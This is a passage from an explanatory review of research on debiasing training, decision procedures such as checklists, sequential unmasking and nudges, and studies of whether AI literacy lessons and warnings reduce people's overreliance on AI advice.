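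Their average also obscures conflicting results for particular biases. Judging probability by resemblance seemed especially hard to overcome in the combined trials, but it fell the most of any bias in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment, by more than one standard deviation even after 12 weeks. Their game taught exact rules for such problems, such as that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A bias may persist despite general advice but shrink once people know a rule that settles the question. However, after 12 weeks the video had reduced this bias about as much as the game had, so practice with feedback can't explain the result.

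### The transfer problem

The most serious objection to debiasing training is the lack of transfer, psychologists' term for carrying a skill over from trained tasks to new situations. In a 2018 interview reported in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman allowed that long training might teach people to reason when something prompts them to, but added that "the world doesn't provide cues." A student in a statistics exam knows to use statistics, but nothing reminds the same student to do so when choosing a restaurant from three glowing reviews.

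Plenty of evidence supports this objection. Weather forecasters are well calibrated when they predict rain but overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers using examples from one of two subject areas, then tested them on both. The choice of examples made no difference immediately afterwards, but two weeks later people did better in the area they had studied, so their use of the rule had begun to depend on the examples they had learned it from.

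Aczel and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching recognition. They gave 100 Hungarian students a three-hour course, while 54 others had no training. For some biases, the students heard only an explanation, real-life examples and ways to avoid the error. For others, they also compared stories that looked different but contained the same mistake, recalled making it themselves, and planned what to do next time. After four weeks, explanation alone had produced no detectable improvement. The fuller method helped only with a group of four statistical errors, on which students did better than those with no training but not significantly better than those who had heard only the explanation. On one of the four, neglecting sample size, the fuller method did significantly better than explanation alone. Yet 46% of the trained students said they had made some everyday decision differently because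 of the course. Each bias had only one test question, so the study could have missed modest improvements, but it gives little reason to trust people's own reports that training has changed them.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge's *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They offered the missing-neighbour game to business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a case in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

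In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The payoffs favour racing unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows past engine failures at various temperatures, and on its own it shows no clear pattern. A second graph, on a different scale, shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a launch in cold weather in 1986.

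Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before they saw the case and 108 had not. Most students in both groups made the wrong choice, which was to race, but the share was 58.8% among trained students and 72.2% among untrained ones, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes trained students as 29% less likely to choose the wrong option, but the publisher's current abstract gives 19%. The corrected figure fits the raw percentages, since 13.4 is 18.6% of 72.2. On a standard conversion, the effect is about 0.33 standard deviations, which is close to the average in the 2025 meta-analysis and much smaller than the game's effects in the laboratory.

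The students picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up for earlier dates. Trained students scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, though the game itself may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they adjusted for test scores and grades. It also remained among students who played within a few days before or after the case, for whom the exact date should matter less. Among the 50 who played within a day of it, half of the trained students raced, compared with 85.7% of those who had not yet trained. The sample is too small to trust the size of that gap, but the gap should have shrunk if self-selection explained the whole result.

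How long the benefit lasted is less certain. Among the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race, which is not significantly worse than the 56.8% among recently trained students. But it is only nine percentage points below the untrained rate, and with so few students, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

On balance, the study weakens the strongest form of the transfer objection, which holds that training does nothing without a reminder. The training game was about fraud at a drug company, while the case was about motor racing and had a different format. But a case in a business class still invites people to think hard about data. The study does not show whether the training would work without that invitation, such as when someone gets a fluent answer from a chatbot on a busy afternoon.

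### Better judgment or more doubt

Sellier and colleagues' result also doesn't show whether the training helped students tell when caution was warranted. Every student solved a single case in which the cautious option was right, so a course that made people more reluctant to take any risk would have produced the same improvement.

The students' written reasons don't show whether training reduced their bias or simply made them more cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. They were also less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues tested the caution explanation by adjusting for confidence, and the effect of training remained, though only just. But confidence is a poor measure of caution, because a cautious person can be sure that withdrawing is right. A second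 case, in which the data favoured racing, would have been a better test.

Bishop and colleagues included a test of this sort in their study, which compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses at the same university. The class taught five rules and introduced each with an easy example. In one example, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Nearly everyone sees the mistake, and the class then agrees on a rule and a rhyme to go with it: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls."

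Students spent the rest of the semester on harder cases where they had their own opinions, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. The teachers mixed problems for different rules, so students had to work out which rule applied. When a student got a problem wrong, the teacher reminded them of the easy example they had already accepted.

On the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, and rated how strongly the facts supported the conclusion, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). Five conclusions broke a rule, and two were reasonable. The table shows average ratings. It leaves out the rule about the gambler's fallacy (expecting luck to even out), where students did well before the class and had little room to improve.

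| Argument | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, after | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: cause inferred from correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Faulty: regression to the mean ignored | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Faulty: past spending used as a reason to continue | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Faulty: better alternatives ignored | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
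| Reasonable causal conclusion | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Reasonable course of action | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.12 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

Over the semester, trained students' ratings of the faulty arguments fell by 1.6 to 4 points, while their ratings of the reasonable ones fell by about 0.2, showing that they had become better at telling the two apart. The effects on the four faulty arguments ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations, far above the average in the meta-analysis. After 16 months, trained students still rated faulty arguments much lower than untrained students did. They also rated the reasonable ones somewhat lower, by 0.5 and 0.7 points, although half of the larger gap had existed before the class. Bishop and colleagues concede that the training may have produced a little unwarranted doubt as well as better judgment.

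The study has serious limits. Students chose their own courses, only 28 of the 113 trained students took the final test, and each test had only one question per rule. The final questions were new, but they came in the same format and from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the class, so anyone who had spent a semester finding holes in arguments would have recognized what the questions called for. The results are good evidence that people can keep a skill for more than a year, but weaker evidence that they use it without being prompted.

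The more successful programmes generally taught rules specific enough that people could tell when one had been broken, then gave them practice and feedback. They also mostly tested people on problems similar to the ones they had practised. AI users can rarely count on these conditions. Sunk-cost arguments all mention money or effort already spent, so students can learn to spot them. But AI errors such as invented citations, outdated statistics and arithmetic mistakes have little in common except that they are wrong, and the user may never discover them.

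The easiest rules to teach for AI advice are therefore probably those that apply to something the user can see, such as "Look up every citation before filing," whether or not the answer seems doubtful. A lawyer can follow that rule without sensing that anything is wrong, but still has to remember it when busy.

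## Changing the decision procedure instead of the person

The other branch of debiasing research changes the task rather than people's knowledge or habits. It uses a form, a program or the order of work so that people don't have to rely on memory. Some of its methods make people think again before they decide, and others produce a good outcome even if people don't think about the decision.

### Considering the opposite

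People who lean towards an answer tend to look for support and stop once they find some. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a simple countermeasure in two experiments. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment assessed new research about it. Some had instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible, while others had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

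The likely reason is that most people already believe they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. The question about opposite results gives them a specific task, and doing it brings to mind objections they would otherwise have missed.

The same method works on anchoring, the tendency for the first number people hear to influence their estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, had car experts value a used car after hearing someone suggest a price. Experts who first listed arguments against that price were less influenced by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that the anchor still influenced people's estimates while the counterarguments shifted them the other way.

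Asking people to list objections may work less well for AI advice than for anchors. The anchors in these experiments are deliberately too high or too low, so moving away from them usually improves the estimate. AI advice is often correct, and people asked to list objections to correct advice can usually think of some. For the AI and user in the first section's table, the prompt would beat simply accepting the advice only if it made people reject wrong advice at least 2.7 times as often as correct advice.

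The prompt is a built-in safeguard only if people must answer it every time before they can proceed. Someone who has only learned the technique still has to remember to use it.

### Withholding information until a first judgment

Considering the opposite is meant to correct an influence that has already taken hold. Forensic scientists have developed a way to keep such an influence from affecting a judgment too early.

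After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Once the examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find features in the blurred print from the bag that resembled his. According to Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), this finding was part of the reason the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners analyse the evidence before they look at the suspect.

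The general method is called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works roughly as follows:

1. Somebody removes information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as whether the suspect has confessed.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. If the examiner changes the first analysis, the record shows what changed and when.

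An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) lists the expanded version's three criteria for deciding what an expert should see first: how unlikely the information is to cause bias, how objective it is and how relevant it is. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

Irrelevant information affects experts' judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Withholding such facts must prevent this error, since examiners can't be swayed by information they don't have.

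It is less certain how much the order matters when all the information is relevant, because the examiner eventually sees everything and can still change the first judgment for a bad reason. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, recommend the method for psychiatric evaluations in court cases but say that techniques for reducing bias there are still at an early stage. They also concede that decades of treatment records may have no obvious best order. Crime scene investigators may need the background to know what to look for, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how the method would work there in practice.

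Still, sequential unmasking has an advantage over a general call for doubt. The expert first makes an independent judgment, and if later information conflicts with it, the expert has a reason to look again. This helps experts know when to be vigilant, at least when their own judgment is good. Some AI tools similarly hide their advice until the user has answered.

### The surgical safety checklist

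A checklist mainly protects against forgetting. Surgeons know they should confirm which leg to operate on, but in a busy operating theatre everyone may assume that someone else has.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, someone reads the items aloud. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that any antibiotics have been given in time, and counts the instruments and sponges. Members also introduce themselves by name and role, which is meant to make it easier to speak up later.

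MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reports on a study of more than 7,600 patients, some treated before a surgical checklist was introduced and some after. Complications fell by 36%, and deaths fell by almost half.

Hospitals around the world adopted the list. From 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported very high use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 procedures from three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

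| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklist may have saved some lives there, but its benefit is unlikely to have been as large as in the eight hospitals.

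One explanation is that Ontario's staff did not really use the list. Lucian Leape, a prominent patient safety researcher, took this view in an editorial published alongside the study. A hospital that has to report its compliance has a reason to get the boxes ticked, and a nurse can tick them while the surgeon is still scrubbing in. Even in the eight hospitals, which had researchers on site and local teams to introduce the list, the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from about 34% to 57%.

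Another explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals would have been credited to the checklist, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care. Ontario's hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, and some may already have been doing much of what the list required. Three months may have been too short for teams to change how they worked.

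These explanations are compatible, and Ontario's figures can't show how much each one matters. Leape's explanation is the most relevant to AI tools, because a reviewer who is required to tick "I have checked the AI's sources" on a form can do so without checking them.

### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no active choice. It changes what happens without having to change anyone's judgment. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a European comparison in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that presume consent than in countries where people have to sign up. Countries differ in other ways too, and some registered donors may never have thought about donation, but inaction clearly accounts for much of the gap.

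A default is useful when its designer knows which option is usually better. But nobody knows in advance which AI answers are wrong, and a form prefilled with the AI's answer makes acceptance the default. It is safer to make the checking automatic, so that a search for sources runs unless the user turns it off.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that doesn't forbid any of them or significantly alter their cost. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 in the version they first published). They divided nudges into three groups. Information nudges describe the options differently, such as by telling households how much energy their neighbours use. Structure nudges, which include defaults, rearrange the options. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they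 already intend to do.

Researchers disagree about how much of that average comes from publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several statistical models of this bias. The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the average effect is zero than if it is not. A value near 1 favours neither possibility.

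| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.95 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 33.84 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 1.12 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 9.05 |

For nudges as a whole, the data in the reanalysis favour neither an effect nor the absence of one, though its title is easy to misread as evidence that nudges don't work. The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges and moderate for assistance nudges. For structure nudges the evidence is inconclusive, and when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the odds shifted to about three to one in favour of an effect.

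In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They put more weight on how widely the results vary, and name defaults as one of the few nudges they would expect to have large and consistent effects.

Other critics think averaging the effects is itself a mistake. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the studies behind some of the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which customers ate more when a cafeteria served pasta portions 50% larger than usual. The researcher behind that study told them it had nothing to do with nudging. At the other extreme was an online experiment in which people chose fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu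 listed them separately. An average of these two results does not describe the effect of either intervention.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds a statistical objection to the corrected averages, which are near zero largely because the models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically. Since about 91% of the published effects are positive, that assumption implies a great many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. Replication Index puts the average of the positive effects at 0.37 after correction, with a wide interval of 0.14 to 0.60. That figure helps show that some nudges work, but it is a poor forecast for a new nudge because nobody can know beforehand that its effect will be positive.

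The best way around the problem is to use a complete set of trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two American nudge units, teams that test such methods for government agencies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' raised it by 1.4 points.

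Small samples help explain the gap. In DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. An academic trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. On the usual assumptions, its result would be statistically significant only if it were at least 4.4 points, which is about three times the nudge units' average. If journals mostly publish significant results, most published trials will be ones that either overestimated a small effect by chance or tested a nudge with a large effect. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

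Even a 1.4-point effect can be worthwhile when the nudge is a reworded letter that costs almost nothing. But this comparison can't show whether defaults work, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded them. The nudge units had tested only two defaults, both in a single trial. They mostly sent letters and emails that simplified a message, reminded people of something or told them what others did.

The word "nudge" therefore covers both remedies for overreliance. A letter or reminder, like a warning label on a chatbot, works only if the reader notices it and acts, and the corrected evidence is weakest for such measures. The evidence for defaults, which work even on people who never notice them, has held up better so far. Designers therefore have more reason to doubt a better-worded warning than an automatic check, though none of these analyses was about AI advice.

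The effects of nudges aimed at professionals vary just as much. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reviewed nudges to get clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from treatment. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new nudge would probably fall, ran from a 63% reduction in the odds to a 47-fold increase. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. A hospital or law firm that adds a safeguard to an AI tool would have to measure the effect for itself.

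### Steering people or building their competence

Many philosophers object to nudges even when they work. A default steers people towards an outcome someone else chose, often without their noticing and without giving them a reason. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) collects several objections: that nudges escape democratic control because they are hard to see, that they impose the designer's values, and that they bypass people's ability to reason.

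In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed boosts as an alternative to nudges. A boost builds a skill that people can use for their own ends. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Many people, including doctors, think a positive result means that the patient is probably ill. A boost teaches them to restate the problem in whole numbers. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of the 98 positive results are correct. Somebody who learns this method can apply it to any test. The effect of a boost should last, whereas behaviour usually goes back to what it was when a designer removes a nudge.

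Boosts have the same transfer problem as training against bias. A doctor who can do the calculation on paper may not think to do it when a result arrives on a busy ward.

Defenders of nudges also reply that nudges control people less than the objection implies. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), research has found that nudges work about as well when people know about them, and that their effect depends on whether people already wanted the option they promote. If so, designers can disclose a nudge without making it much less effective.

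Dung also considers the defence that weak nudges harm autonomy less because people can easily resist them. He answers that the harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the benefit. An influence that changes few decisions can be just as hidden as one that changes many, so a nudge that achieves little is harder to justify than one that achieves a lot.

The autonomy objection applies to some procedures much more than others. Considering the opposite and sequential unmasking don't favour any particular answer, and both give people more chance to reason for themselves. A surgical checklist does direct behaviour, but it protects the patient, whose interests should count for more than a surgeon's wish to skip the sponge count. The objection is strongest when a tool overrules users on matters that affect only them.

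A better argument for competence is that a safeguard protects people only where somebody has installed it. A lawyer whose filing software catches invented citations has no such help when advising a client by email, and may have lost the habit of checking citations.

### When making people think is an interesting result

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data, raises a different doubt in a post on a statistics blog. Researchers in several fields have reported that people make better decisions about sharing news, using AI advice or protecting their passwords when something interrupts them and makes them think. Hullman's first reaction to such results is disappointment that an interruption was enough to improve the decisions.

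Hullman admits that this is partly a prejudice in favour of clever solutions. But if a pop-up is enough to prevent a bad decision, people probably weren't deliberating in the first place, and the experiment has mainly shown that they weren't paying attention. It is harder to help people who think carefully but go wrong because they start from a mistaken belief, since making them pause won't give them the knowledge they lack.

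A commenter on the post argues that interrupting people is harder than it sounds. He recalls driving 45 minutes to work and realising in the car park that he had paid no attention to any of the drive. People rarely interrupt themselves, which is a good reason to build interruptions into the procedure.

Hullman also suggests treating the effect of a plain interruption as a baseline. An experiment on AI advice would then need at least three groups: one that sees the advice as usual, one that has to stop and think before accepting it, and one that also gets something more specific, such as an explanation or a question about the opposite answer. If the third group does no better than the second, the explanation or question has added nothing. Lord and colleagues made roughly this comparison in 1984, between an instruction to be fair and careful and an instruction to consider the opposite, and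 considering the opposite worked better.

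## Teaching people to be sceptical of AI

AI literacy training is narrower than the programmes described so far, which dealt with biases in general. It teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such training could correct specific misconceptions, since many users don't realise that a language model's explanation of its own answer may be inconsistent or misleading. They also suggest giving the public plain summaries of what a model does well and badly, because most people can't tell from a score of 85% on a technical benchmark how well the model will answer their own questions.

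### Lessons on how AI works and fails

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short lesson on Estonian students in their last year of school. All 36 students in the analysis read a general introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also read how it works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. This group's reading took about four minutes in all. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, which was right on four and wrong on four.

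Students who had the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, and that difference was statistically significant. Students were about 2.3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one without the lesson, but only 1.4 times as likely with it.

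A common way to separate discrimination from blanket scepticism comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of research on wartime radar operators. For AI advice, the measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. If people reject right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero, however much they reject in total. A separate measure, response bias, captures their overall leaning towards accepting or rejecting. The averages in Puppart and Aru's experiment give a d′ of roughly 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it, so the lesson seems to have made students more doubtful but less discriminating.

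The sample was tiny, however, and judging by the spread of the scores, the lesson's true effect on acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and one by Chiang and Yin in which a caution about unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Perhaps the Estonian lesson helped less because the students already knew ChatGPT made mistakes. Those who had the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

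Puppart and Aru also found that students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, while students who took longer over its right answers rejected more of those. More thought went with more rejection in both cases, and it often didn't lead to a solution. When students rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only about a third of the time. Overall they solved 43% of the puzzles, when copying ChatGPT every time would have given them 50%. (The design made this worse, because students who rejected ChatGPT's answer could no longer choose it, even if they worked out that it was right.)

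Doubting AI can also lead students to wrong answers outside the laboratory. In a field study of students using ChatGPT on quizzes, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) counted 46 cases in which a student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, and 13 in which a student followed an incorrect one. These counts don't show that students were too sceptical, because ChatGPT may have given many more correct suggestions than incorrect ones. But they do show that more blanket scepticism would do most of its damage by adding to the more common error, ignoring correct suggestions.

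### A longer lesson with practice

The results were better when pupils practised. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. It covered how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. They could see almost at once whether their prediction had been right.

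Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
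| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on whether the prompt had been good than other pupils' did. Workshop pupils therefore seem better at telling good prompts from bad ones, but the direct test was inconclusive. Their d′ for accepting prompts, a measure of this ability, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for pupils without the workshop, and the gap could be due to chance.

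Pupils also needed to know what to do after rejecting something. Those without the workshop scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they kept it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Training may therefore make mistaken scepticism less harmful, even if it doesn't make scepticism much more accurate, because people who reject something good can still recover.

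Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop or comparison group according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. A poor prompt is also easier to spot than a wrong answer, since a pupil can compare it with the problem on the page. The study is good evidence that practice changes how pupils use a chatbot two days later, but weak evidence about whether they could catch a convincing mistake.

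### Twenty hours of training for physicians

A trial in Pakistan tested much longer training on people with much more relevant knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. For 22 randomly chosen physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

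Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were accurate in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

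The averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group would have averaged only about 62% on the cases with planted errors. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial can't show whether the training had any effect, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 60 of its participants were trained.

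The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Some physicians who followed a planted error might have missed the diagnosis anyway. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to train only half the physicians, then give some in each half sound advice, some flawed advice and some none.

A later trial suggests that physicians who have been taught that ChatGPT can be wrong also benefit from guidance on which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them again with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average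 judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who had only the training (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave physicians a rough indication of which recommendations to doubt, which the training couldn't do, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure.

### Warnings about AI error

Many chatbots carry a short disclaimer, which costs far less than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the best evidence for such warnings. In three experiments, people imagined they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants classified 60 samples and then another 25. Most groups had recommendations from a simulated AI for the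 first 60, but none had them for the last 25. The AI diagnosed 50 of the 60 correctly, but it always misdiagnosed one kind of sample, in which the two colours were fairly close in number.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

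| Experiment | What people read | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

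The last column matters because people can learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reported an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they no longer had it. A warning that reduces this acquired bias therefore protects people even when they are working without the AI.

The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings, which roughly halved errors both while people were using the AI and afterwards. In all three experiments, average error rates on the samples where the AI was right stayed below 2% with or without a warning. So where the warnings worked, they helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones rather than making them reject everything.

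The other results are weaker. In the third experiment, the same general warning lowered errors from 35% to 32% while the AI was on, which was not a significant difference. People who had read the warning still made eight times as many errors as those who worked alone, even though the answer was in plain view. Combining the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without.

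In the third experiment, it is unclear whether the warning reduced the bias people acquired from the AI. After the AI was switched off, people who had not read the warning differed significantly from those who had never had AI, while people who had read it did not. But the two groups that had used AI did not differ significantly from each other.

Vicente and Matute also recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Only the students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the work with AI.

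A warning had no useful effect in a harder task. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone first, then with simulated AI advice on a later day. Everyone learned that the AI was good but sometimes made mistakes. Half also read a warning that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that their own intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

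The cautioned group rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% in the other group. In an analysis that accounted for how well each person had done alone, the instruction had no reliable effect on the harm from wrong advice, but it slightly reduced the benefit from right advice. The two groups had read fairly similar information, so a big difference would have been surprising. Still, the instruction resembles the disclaimers on chatbots, a parallel that TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, points out in its summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

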